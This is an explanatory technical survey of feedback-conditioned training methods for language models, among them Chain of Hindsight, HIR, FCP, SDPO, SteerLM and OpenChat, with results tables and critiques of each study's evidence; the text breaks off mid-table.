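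Fang and colleagues' method, CLHA, raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. It also trains the model to imitate preferred answers directly, but only those with a reward score above zero. A developer could apply the same threshold to CoH by labelling the omelette reply "less bad", though this requires a reward model, which CoH was meant to avoid.

#### The cost in sequence length

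Suppose a question has 100 tokens and each answer has 150. Two separate training sequences contain 500 tokens, while a paired sequence contains 400 plus labels because it includes the question only once. Pairing alone therefore doesn't increase the number of tokens. Training on each answer separately and on the pair in both orders, as the released code does, brings the total to 1,300 plus labels.

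Pairing answers makes each sequence longer, though, and in a standard Transformer the computation needed to relate every token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the length. About six such answers would fill the code's default limit of 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues list long sequences as a limitation of their method, particularly with several rounds of feedback. Generation requires no extra computation unless the user includes an earlier answer in the prompt.

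### Results on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J and the open OPT models on three sets of human comparisons:

- WebGPT has 19,578 comparisons between answers to questions.
- Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) consists of pairs of conversations with an assistant.
- The summarisation data consists of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

"Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback" compares CoH with the pretrained model and four other kinds of training. Plain fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers, which makes it a form of filtering. Conditional fine-tuning puts a feedback label before each single answer. The other two are fine-tuning with an added unlikelihood loss on the rejected answers and RLHF with PPO. For the main evaluation, 75 people hired through an outside platform compared outputs in pairs, choosing the better one or a tie. They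 judged summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives averages over these criteria, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| CoH against | Summaries: CoH better | Summaries: other better | Dialogue: CoH better | Dialogue: other better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
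| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The third row is the most relevant to the value of pairs. A perfect learner asked for a "good" answer would reproduce the distribution of answers that won their comparisons, whether it was trained with plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers, conditional fine-tuning or CoH. But the raters preferred CoH to both other methods on both tasks. If the gap is real, it must come from how a finite network learns from finite data, and the extra information in the paired sequences is a plausible cause. However, the pairs also change how many tokens the model trains on for each comparison, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

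CoH's lead over other methods varied with the criterion. In dialogue, it beat conditional fine-tuning by 20.0 percentage points on harmlessness and 9.5 on helpfulness, with nearly half of the helpfulness comparisons tied. In summarization, it beat PPO by 6.9 points on accuracy and 20.3 on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary contains. Longer summaries can cover more, and although the paper doesn't compare lengths, the CoH summary is longer than the original GPT-J's in three of the four examples printed there.

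The paper also doesn't report the number of comparisons, which makes the uncertainty hard to judge. The average lead over PPO on summaries is 14.5 points. With 500 independent comparisons, the margin of error on that lead would be about 7.5 points. With 100, it would be about 17 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

The methods ranked similarly on automatic measures. CoH had the highest ROUGE scores on summaries, followed by RLHF, with conditional fine-tuning close behind. For dialogue, the team tested how accurately each model identified which of two conversations people had preferred. This test suits methods that train on labelled conversations better than PPO, which uses a separate reward model for judging.

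### The PPO baseline and the pseudo-dialogues

Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO and its reward model to get the best possible results. But they don't report the reward the PPO model reached or its KL divergence from the reference model, so readers can't tell how well the reinforcement learning worked.

The win rates suggest that the PPO baseline was fairly weak. On summaries, CoH led PPO by 14.5 points, plain fine-tuning by 15.8 and conditional fine-tuning by 12.7, so PPO seems to have gained very little over imitating the preferred summaries. These comparisons are indirect, since the raters did not compare PPO with the other two methods. PPO did better in the later GPT-J experiment by Abadal Lloret and colleagues, where its summaries beat Quark's. Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence that CoH beat this particular PPO model than that it beats reinforcement learning in general.

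A separate weakness is that the dialogue evaluation did not use live conversations. Having people chat with every model would have been expensive, so the team built "pseudo-dialogues" from the preferred conversations in the HH data. They kept the human's messages and replaced each of the assistant's replies in turn with one from the tested model, which generated it from the human's messages and its own earlier replies.

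The human in these conversations was replying to a different assistant. Suppose the original assistant suggested three recipes and the person wrote, "Can you tell me more about the second one?" If the tested model has offered only one recipe, or asked about allergies first, that message no longer makes sense. This affects every method, but it is worse for models whose replies differ more from the originals. The test may therefore favour training that imitates the HH answers over PPO, which can move further from them. It also can't measure how a person would react to a bad reply, such as by pressing the model for something harmful.

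The raters' instructions were also unusual in defining a helpful dialogue by active listening, empathy and an exchange of perspectives, as well as by whether it led to a solution. A polite model could score well on the first three criteria without being more useful.

### Varied wording against plain labels

Liu and colleagues conclude that natural-language feedback improves the results. They tested this by training a version of CoH with only binary feedback and asking the 75 raters to compare its summaries with the standard version's. In the paper's table, the standard version won 15.1 per cent of comparisons and the binary-feedback version 10.6 per cent, with 74.3 per cent ties. In the text, the two win rates are 14.1 and 11.6 per cent. Both pairs add up to 25.7 per cent, so the share of ties is the same and each win rate differs by one percentage point.

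Either way, the difference is small. A lead of 4.5 points would need about 480 comparisons to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and a lead of 2.5 points nearly 1,600. The two versions also did about equally well against PPO. The standard version won by 45.3 to 30.8 per cent, and the plain version by 42.4 to 32.1.

This result would be expected from the design, because the longer templates contain no more information about the answer than "good" and "bad" do. When the team simplified the templates in the released code in March 2023, it also reported similar performance. The experiment provides little evidence about feedback that explains what is wrong with a particular answer, as in the later work on verbal feedback for programs.

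### Model size and general ability

CoH's advantage depended on model size. On summaries, the smallest models did slightly worse with CoH than with the fine-tuning baselines, while the larger ones did better with CoH than with any other method, including RLHF. Liu and colleagues call this a positive scaling trend, but their largest models were far smaller than current ones. Small models may be unable to infer from context how two answers differ, in which case the paired sequences only make the task harder.

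Alignment training can make a model worse at other tasks, so the team tested GPT-J on 22 standard language tasks before and after fine-tuning. With no examples in the prompt, the average score was 40.60 for the original model, 40.54 after plain fine-tuning and 40.95 after CoH. About four fifths of CoH's gain over the original came from one task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the score rose from 36.5 to 42.8. In that task, the model has to work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to. CoH did no visible damage, probably in part because of the added pretraining loss, but there is little sign of a general improvement.

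The team also tested whether comparisons between mediocre answers can substitute for good examples. They used CoH to fine-tune LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on the three comparison datasets. Raters judged the resulting model about as good as Koala, a LLaMA model trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was much stronger than the systems that produced the comparison data. Plain and conditional fine-tuning on the same comparisons produced models much worse than Koala. Training on both the comparisons and Koala's data gave slightly better results than training on Koala's data alone.

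### Tests by other groups

CoH has had less favourable results when other researchers used it as a baseline for their own methods. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduces PRO, which trains a model to give each answer a higher probability than every answer ranked below it. The study fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the HH data with PRO, CoH, plain fine-tuning, RLHF, DPO and RRHF, another ranking method. It scored the results with a reward model and with BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference answer.

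All the fine-tuned models improved on the original LLaMA-7B in both BLEU and reward. CoH had higher BLEU scores than PRO but a lower reward, which the study calls mediocre. This fits the calculation for a perfect learner. A model asked for "good" with no earlier answer should write much like the answers in the data, because winning a single comparison is weak selection. Its text would share many words with the reference answers without being much better than typical ones. However, the reward model may have its own biases, and PRO's objective is closer to how reward models are trained.

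Fang and colleagues also tested CLHA against CoH, again with LLaMA-7B and the HH data, which has about 161,000 training comparisons. They report that CLHA outperformed the other methods on reward scores, automatic evaluation and human judgement. In all three papers, the authors' own method came first. Model size is unlikely to explain why CoH did worse here than in the original experiments, since LLaMA-7B is slightly larger than GPT-J.

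The two retests show that CoH can perform worse than methods whose losses compare two answers' probabilities directly. Neither included conditional fine-tuning with a single label, so they don't test whether a model learns more from a pair than from a single labelled answer. The study that introduced KTO, a preference loss, later used the single-label version as its conditional baseline. The only direct evidence for using pairs is therefore the original comparison with conditional fine-tuning.

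## Instructions rewritten after the answer is seen

The labels in Chain of Hindsight mark which of two answers is better. A label can also describe what an answer achieved, so an answer that fails one instruction can serve as an example of following another. The idea comes from robotics. In language models, it first involved a choice between two fixed instructions and now also includes full written critiques.

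### Every attempt reaches some goal

Suppose a hockey player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hindsight Experience Replay* that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

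Their method, HER, is for agents that receive a goal as part of their input. After each attempt, the program stores the actions with the original goal and again with a goal that the attempt reached, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns from both records. In one test, the agent had to turn one string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 at every step until the strings matched. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that starts out flipping bits at random will almost never see a success. But every attempt ends at some string, and HER counts the attempt as a success at reaching that string. A standard algorithm, DQN, solved the task for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it.

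HER requires a way to find a goal that a given outcome satisfies. If a robot has pushed a box, that goal is the box's final position. If the outcome is a written answer, a person or a program has to work out which instruction it fits, because text has no equivalent of a final position.

### One wrong count, two new instructions

*The Wisdom of Hindsight* uses reasoning questions such as how many fruits someone has, given a mixed list of their six fruits and three musical instruments. The right answer is 6, but suppose the model counts every item and answers 9.

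| Instruction | Question | Answer | Does the answer fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a correct answer | How many fruits do I have? | 9 | No |
| Generate a wrong answer | How many fruits do I have? | 9 | Yes |
| Generate a correct answer | How many things do I have? | 9 | Yes |

The third row is closest to the hockey example because it turns the failure into a correct demonstration of a related task, but writing it requires someone to notice where the 9 came from. The second row only requires a check against the known answer. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* tests this second kind of relabelling. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), could in principle use any instruction, but the experiments use only the two in the table, so in practice it is conditional fine-tuning with a correctness tag written as a request.

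### Sampling, relabelling and two extra terms

HIR alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions with the instruction to generate a correct answer. In the relabelling phase, a script compares each final answer with the known one, keeps the instruction if they match, and otherwise replaces "correct" with "wrong". The model then trains on the relabelled data with the next-token loss. HIR also cuts some answers at a random point and trains the model to write only the rest, with an instruction that fits that part.

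The team added two terms to this loss. The first is contrastive. If a prompt means a question together with its instruction, the term is

− Σᵢ log [ p(answer i | prompt i) / Σₖ p(answer i | prompt k) ]

where k runs over all the prompts in a batch. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that answer i belongs to prompt i if every prompt is equally likely beforehand. With two prompts, an answer that has a probability of 0.2 under both adds 0.69 to the loss. If its probability under the wrong prompt falls to 0.02, it adds only 0.10. The term is meant to stop the model from giving the same answer whatever the instruction. However, most prompts in a batch contain different questions, so a model can often tell them apart by the question alone and still ignore the instruction.

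The second term penalises low entropy, where the model puts nearly all the probability on a few answers. HIR trains the model on its own samples, so a model that settled on one answer too early would stop producing anything new to learn from. The contrastive term has a weight of 1 and the entropy term a weight of 0.001.

### Twelve reasoning tasks

The team fine-tuned FLAN-T5-large, an instruction-following model from Google, separately on each of 12 BigBench tasks, training on 80 per cent of the questions and testing on the rest. Ten of the tasks are multiple choice. In the tracking tasks, for example, several people swap balls and the model has to work out who ends up with which ball.

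The PPO baseline received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Final-Answer RL filters the model's own answers and trains only on the correct ones. Ordinary fine-tuning trained on the correct answers from the dataset, which the other methods could use only to check the model's attempts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Untrained | PPO | Final-Answer RL | HIR | Fine-tuning |
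|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, 5 objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Object counting | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

The comparison with Final-Answer RL is the most useful, since both methods used the same code and settings and differed in whether they kept wrong answers. HIR's average lead is 11.5 points, more than half of which comes from the two harder tracking tasks. Without them, the lead would be about 6 points. Wrong answers should help most when there are few options, because a wrong choice among three options rules out a third of them, while a wrong attempt at sorting words rules out almost nothing. On word sorting, HIR did no better than Final-Answer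 RL.

HIR's 44-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning on tracking five objects is harder to explain. A correct answer already implies that the other options are wrong, so the relabelled failures contained no information that fine-tuning lacked. The gain probably came from how HIR trains. An ablation on three tasks supports this. Accuracy on logical deduction with three objects fell from 91.7 to 48.3 per cent without the entropy term, and to 23.3 per cent without label smoothing, which stops a model from becoming too certain of each next token. The team did not test HIR without the contrastive term. Results also varied oddly with model size. For example, the smaller FLAN-T5-base reached 68.3 per cent on tracking seven objects, while the larger model reached 42.6.

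PPO's low scores are weaker evidence because the team searched 16 settings on a single task and used the best one for all twelve tasks. The listed settings also leave only two of the network's layers trainable.

### From two instructions to written critiques

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* proposes the feedback-conditional policy (FCP), which uses written comments on answers as labels. Comments can include more than whether an answer is right, for example that it is correct but long-winded. A reference model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the policy learns to produce that answer from the question with the comment placed in front of it. To use the policy, the user writes the comment they want the answer to receive.

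As in the first section, the target distribution follows from Bayes' rule, but here the label is a critique. It reweights each of the reference model's answers by how likely the critic is to write that critique about it.

This is also the optimum of the RLHF objective with β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the critic would write that critique. Maximising this reward directly would require the probability of a particular sentence of praise, and a human critic supplies sentences without probabilities. The team therefore reverses the KL divergence, so that the target distribution comes first and the trained model second. The average now runs over answers and critiques that have already been collected, and minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

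average of log pθ(answer | question, critique)

This step uses the next-token loss on the answers. It doesn't require sorting the critiques into good and bad, so mixed ones can stay as they are.

In its second stage, FCP trains the model on new answers. The program draws a favourable critique from a pool, the model answers a question conditioned on it, and the critic comments on the answer. The model then trains on the answer paired with the new comment instead of the original critique. If it was asked for a "clear and correct" solution and wrote a muddled one, it trains on that solution paired with a comment calling it muddled. Quark corrects its reward tokens in the same way, but it keeps all its old samples, whereas FCP trains each round only on that round's answers.

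### FCP against scores

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on mathematics problems and general reasoning questions. The critic, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, also scored each answer from 0 to 10. GRPO used these scores, so both methods had the same judge. Filtering kept only correct answers. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

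| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtering | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On stored answers, FCP did slightly worse than filtering. With fresh answers, it roughly matched the best GRPO result in each column. The leads of 0.3 points are too small to be meaningful, since changing the number of questions per round moved FCP's mathematics score by 3.4 points. Later in training, GPT-5-nano also scored FCP's answers lower than GRPO's, although the two were about equally accurate. The team takes this as a sign that FCP is less prone to exploiting the scorer's quirks, which is plausible because FCP never optimises the score directly.

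FCP relied on scores and checks more than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5-nano judged correctness using the reference answer. The team discarded questions that the model always or never got right, then kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. The team also used the scores to pick the favourable critiques for the pool.

The clearest evidence that the model used the critiques comes from changing them after training, on a benchmark called MATH500:

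| Requested critique | Accuracy | Answers with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct overall but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

AlphaCode still solved about as many problems under its incorrect tag, but here a bad critique cut accuracy to a quarter of its best value. Praise raised accuracy much less than criticism lowered it, because the base model already scored 63.8 per cent. The critique in the third row specifies a correct answer, yet accuracy was 14.6 points lower than in the first row, a side effect of learning from correlations. Answers under the worst critique also often contained code, so code was probably common in poor answers in the training data.

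### Learning from a copy that has seen the feedback

Detailed criticism is awkward to use as a request because it refers to parts of an answer that hasn't been written yet, such as "third step correctly handles the negative root". GPT-5-nano was instructed to summarize its general impressions without mentioning where an answer went wrong, which made its comments reusable across questions but left out the reasons. Several methods from 2026 use the reasons during training and then remove the critique from the input.

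Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, change the prompt after a second attempt. The model answers, a judge writes a critique, and the model revises its answer with the critique in view. Training then treats the revision as a response to the original question alone. Each revision's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts was right and all four revisions are right, every revision gets a weight of 0.75. GRPO normally subtracts the average reward of the revisions themselves, which would give every revision a weight of zero and provide no training signal.

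With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the learner and a much larger Qwen3 model as the judge, this raised first-attempt accuracy on the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles to 80.2 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for GRPO. On MATH500 the gain was much smaller, from 52.6 to 54.8 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts did little to improve the first, because the model could rely on the critique to correct its answer on the second.

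Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, need no second attempt. Their method, SDPO, gives the feedback to the same model and has it compute new probabilities for the answer it has already written. The model without the feedback (the student) then learns to match the one with it (the teacher):

loss = Σ KL( p(· | question, answer so far) ‖ p(· | question, feedback, answer so far) )

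The sum runs over the positions in the answer, and training holds the second distribution fixed. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability to the few tokens that set the end of the range, while the probabilities of most other tokens stay about the same. If the probability of the plus sign drops from 0.9 to 0.1, that token gets a training signal of log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets zero. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalized every token in the function equally.

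Feedback in SDPO has the opposite role to a critique in FCP. In FCP, "divides by zero" describes the answer to come, so the model is being asked for code that divides by zero. In SDPO the same words describe an earlier attempt, and the teacher shifts towards code that avoids the error. A model trained with FCP also has to learn what the conditions mean, whereas SDPO relies on the model's existing ability to understand feedback in a prompt. After SDPO training, users don't supply a critique and can't steer the model with one. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses SDPO as a baseline and accordingly tests it without feedback. Its version of SDPO uses a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher.

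Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on contest programming problems with feedback such as error messages and failed tests. The model solved 48.8 per cent of the problems when trained with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with GRPO. Half of the tests behind these scores also supplied feedback during training, so both figures probably overstate performance on new problems. SDPO's advantage depended on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It was small for small Qwen3 models, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

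The teacher must also change slowly. When the current student served as the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually broke down. With a teacher frozen at the start of training, accuracy reached 48.8 per cent.

The choice of feedback matters too. The table gives the student's accuracy after a shorter run:

| What the teacher sees besides the question | Student's accuracy |
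|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the same model, if there is one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

Showing the teacher the original attempt lowered accuracy, because it made the teacher more likely to repeat it.

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) look at individual tokens and find that using a correct reference solution as feedback pushes the student to change tokens that were already right. This happens because the solution words even the shared steps differently. A critique that follows the student's own steps affects only the tokens where the reasoning fails. In their experiments, such critiques beat the reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11.

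### What sentences add to a token

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders training methods by how much of a critique they preserve, from the full text down to a single number. Keeping the text helps only if it contains information that a preference token would not. Chain of Hindsight's varied templates only reworded the ranking and made little difference. When Song and colleagues replaced their critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, their self-distillation method did markedly worse. The reasons in a critique therefore seem to matter, at least for methods that use them to repair an answer.

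Text can also distinguish judgements that a single number would merge. A correct but redundant answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8, although a user may want only one of them. A developer could score each quality separately but would have to choose the qualities beforehand, while a critic can mention whatever stands out.

The third advantage is that a pretrained model already knows roughly what "concise" means, whereas it has to learn the meaning of a new token such as Quark's r5, so training should start faster. The FCP team also hopes the model can combine qualities it has mostly seen separately, and compares it to an image generator that can draw a surfing banana after seeing bananas on tables and surfers on waves. A model that has learned from answers described as "correct but verbose" and "concise but wrong" might be able to write one that is both correct and concise,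 even if its training data had few such answers.

### Unreliable critics and unfamiliar requests

A critique is a noisier label than a test result. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and a critic praises 90 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. In every hundred answers, the critic then praises 27 correct and 14 wrong ones, so a model that perfectly learned to earn praise would be right only 66 per cent of the time. Switching FCP from reviewer-style comments to the vaguer reactions of a simulated ordinary user lowered mathematics accuracy from 35.3 to 32.8 per cent, still well above the base model's 27.0. But one model wrote both kinds of comment from one prompt, and real users disagree with each other far more. A careless reader can also give the same "looks good" as a careful one.

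Critiques that mention length can also cause problems when the model trains on its own answers. If the request asks for a concise answer, short answers get comments that call them concise, training on these answers makes the next ones shorter, and the process repeats. In the FCP experiments, answers steadily got shorter and the loss became unstable until the team removed requests that mentioned length. Without these requests, answers grew longer.

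Free text also lets a user request something that no critic ever wrote. The formula for a perfect learner gives no prediction for such a request, because it covers only critiques that can occur in the training data. Even in that data, most sentences of feedback occur once, so the model has to generalise from similar wording instead of counting how often a label goes with an answer. The surfing-banana argument is that it will generalise well. The published tests don't settle this, because their requests came from the same pool of feedback as the training data. A request for "a rigorous proof that a child could follow" would be a harder test, particularly if rigorous answers in the data were usually hard to read.

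## Several quality scores in one prompt

A written critique can mention several qualities of an answer at once, and a list of scores can do the same in a fixed form. For example, a user who wants a helpful but short answer can set a high helpfulness score and a low verbosity score. MaRio, the extension of Quark, used a separate set of reward tokens for each quality. Other methods write the scores into the prompt as ordinary text.

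### SteerLM's attribute strings

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained models at NVIDIA with labels of this form:

*quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0*

Each score is a whole number from 0 to 9. The seven attributes come from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people rated each response. The method has four steps:

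1. Train an attribute predictor. A language model reads a prompt and a response, and learns to write the attribute string that matches the human ratings.
2. Annotate the data. The predictor rescores the 48,800 Open Assistant conversations and also scores 348,600 conversations from Anthropic's HH data, which had no such ratings.
3. Fine-tune a new copy of the base model. The attribute string stands between the prompt and the response, and only the response counts towards the loss.
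4. Sample with high scores and train again. The model writes responses to strings with a quality of 9, the predictor scores them, and the model trains on each response with the scores it actually received.

The predictor replaces human ratings even where they exist, because some raters are stricter than others and some make mistakes. In the fourth step, the program uses only strings that already occur in the data. Seven scores with ten values each allow ten million combinations, and about 400,000 conversations can't cover most of them.

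After training, the default prompt sets quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter model on 80 questions. GPT-4 scored its answers and ChatGPT-3.5's, and the table gives the model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| All Open Assistant data, no attributes | 79.7% |
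| Human ratings as attributes | 96.2% |
| Only the 3,400 samples with the highest quality | 98.1% |
| Predicted attributes instead of human ratings | 102.7% |
| HH data and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Fourth step | 104.2% |

Attributes made the largest difference. Dong and colleagues credit their model's lead over Guanaco 65B, which was trained only on the best Open Assistant responses, to training on the low-quality ones as well. In their ablation, though, restricting the data to the best samples improved the score by 1.9 points (third row). They did not test the best samples without attributes, so we can't tell from the table whether labelling worked better than filtering. The half-point gain from sampling again is too small to mean much with 80 questions.

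GPT-4's preference for longer text may have helped SteerLM, whose answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. Twelve volunteers also ranked the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their rankings imply that SteerLM would win 59 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT-3.5, but the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlap widely.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained their own version of SteerLM on the HH dialogues and got worse results. Their model moved far from the fine-tuned starting model and reached a very high perplexity. Their version differed from the original in several ways, including where the training responses came from, so SteerLM itself may not be the cause.

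### Requested toxicity and measured toxicity

Dong and colleagues tested whether a model's answers match the toxicity score a user sets. They took the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an assistant into harmful replies, requested answers at four levels of toxicity, and scored the answers with the Perspective API.

| Requested toxicity (0–9) | Measured toxicity (0–1) |
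|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Measured toxicity rises with the requested level, but by only 0.04 from the lowest request to the highest. The two scales measure toxicity differently, so a request for 9 need not produce a score near 1. Even so, the model's responses were mild on average when it was asked for maximum toxicity. If the other scores stayed at their defaults, the request also combined the highest toxicity with the highest quality, a pairing that human raters would rarely have given to the same response.

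In one example, humour behaved more like a switch. When a user asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but said it didn't know any at 6 or lower.

### Training towards the requested scores

NVIDIA continued this work with larger models and new ratings. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM to Llama 2 70B with scores from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 21,362 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three raters per response. It also proposed SteerLM 2.0, because the original method doesn't explicitly make the model's answers match the requested scores.

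SteerLM 2.0 computes the target distribution from Bayes' rule instead of leaving the model to infer it from labelled examples. For each prompt, the existing SteerLM model writes ten answers, and each gets the weight

weight = p(answer | prompt) × p(scores | prompt, answer) / q(answer | prompt, scores)

A model fine-tuned without attributes supplies the first factor, and a reward model supplies the second. The denominator is the probability of the answer under the SteerLM model that wrote it. Dividing by this probability corrects for answers that the model writes too often or too rarely. The reward model predicts a single number for each attribute, so the team spreads each prediction over nearby scores. For example, a predicted 3 becomes a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points.

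The program scales the ten weights to add up to 1 and compares each with the answer's share under the model being trained. At the start, every share is 0.1, so training raises the probability of an answer with a weight of 0.4 with a strength of 0.3, and lowers the probability of an answer with a weight of 0.02 with a strength of 0.08. SteerLM 2.0 therefore no longer uses the ordinary next-token loss, which never directly lowers the probability of a training answer.

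The team trained the model for only one request, which set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4 and complexity and verbosity to 2. *HelpSteer* had set all five to 4. The meaning of a score in the prompt depends on the data it came from. Responses in the new data were about three times as long as those in *HelpSteer*, and the team got better answers by asking for 2 on complexity and verbosity.

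All the models below started from Llama 3 70B, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

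SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT-Bench, which has conversations with several requirements, but the team also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints. On the other three tests it scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. None of these benchmarks measures whether an answer has the requested complexity or verbosity, so they don't show whether SteerLM 2.0 achieved its purpose.

A user could probably set two scores independently if their ratings are only weakly correlated in the training data. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the model is trained on very few answers that are high on one and low on the other. Helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of only 0.06, so the data contain helpful answers of every length.

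NVIDIA still documented SteerLM in version 24.09 of its NeMo software guide, which describes it as a different approach from RLHF. The company had also used the method to vary the style of responses in HelpSteer2, generating some of them with randomly chosen attribute scores.

### OpenChat's source labels

Attributes helped more when the training data varied in quality. With the crowdsourced Open Assistant conversations, SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44. With a cleaner set, written mostly by strong models, the original SteerLM method raised it only from 7.96 to 8.17. If attributes help mainly by separating good data from mediocre data, a much cruder label might be enough.

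Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested such a label in *OpenChat*, using about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, roughly 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from GPT-3.5. The prompt named the source model, with "GPT4 Assistant" before GPT-4's answers and "GPT3 Assistant" before GPT-3.5's. Nobody rated the individual answers. After training, the user always used the GPT-4 label.

Their method, C-RLFT, also gives GPT-4 conversations a weight of 1 in the loss and GPT-3.5 conversations a weight of 0.1. The team derives these weights from the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning. All conversations with the same label have the same weight, so a perfect learner would reproduce the data's answer distribution for each label with or without the weights. In a real network, the weights keep the larger GPT-3.5 group from dominating. Its 64,000 conversations have a total weight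 of 6,400, close to the 6,000 of the GPT-4 group.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and compared its answers with those of older OpenAI models on three benchmarks, with language models as judges. The table gives the average win rate.

| Training data | Source label | Weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | No | Equal | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | No | Equal | 64.5% |
| All conversations | No | 1 and 0.1 | 60.5% |
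| All conversations | Yes | Equal | 74.0% |
| All conversations | Yes | 1 and 0.1 | 77.3% |

The first, second and fourth rows compare plain fine-tuning, filtering and conditional fine-tuning. Conditional fine-tuning scored 21.3 points higher than plain fine-tuning and 9.5 points higher than filtering, so the GPT-3.5 conversations were useful once the model could distinguish them from the GPT-4 ones. The judges may have favoured text in GPT-4's style, but this should affect the comparison with filtering less, because the filtered model also learned from GPT-4. Changing the label to GPT-3.5 during generation made the answers substantially worse, which shows that the trained model used the label.

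This is a large effect for a label that can lower the loss by at most 0.29 nats per conversation on average. But a source label can't distinguish a good GPT-4 answer from a bad one, and it offers no control over verbosity or humour. The team acknowledges that its assumption that source indicates quality may be too simple. C-RLFT also needs a much better model to learn from, whereas a scorer can label any text.

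### Two high scores that never occur together

Several scores give users more control, but also let them ask for a combination that no training text has. Suppose people ask how to change a tyre, and the data contain four kinds of answer, scored from 0 to 4.

| Answer | Probability in the data | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
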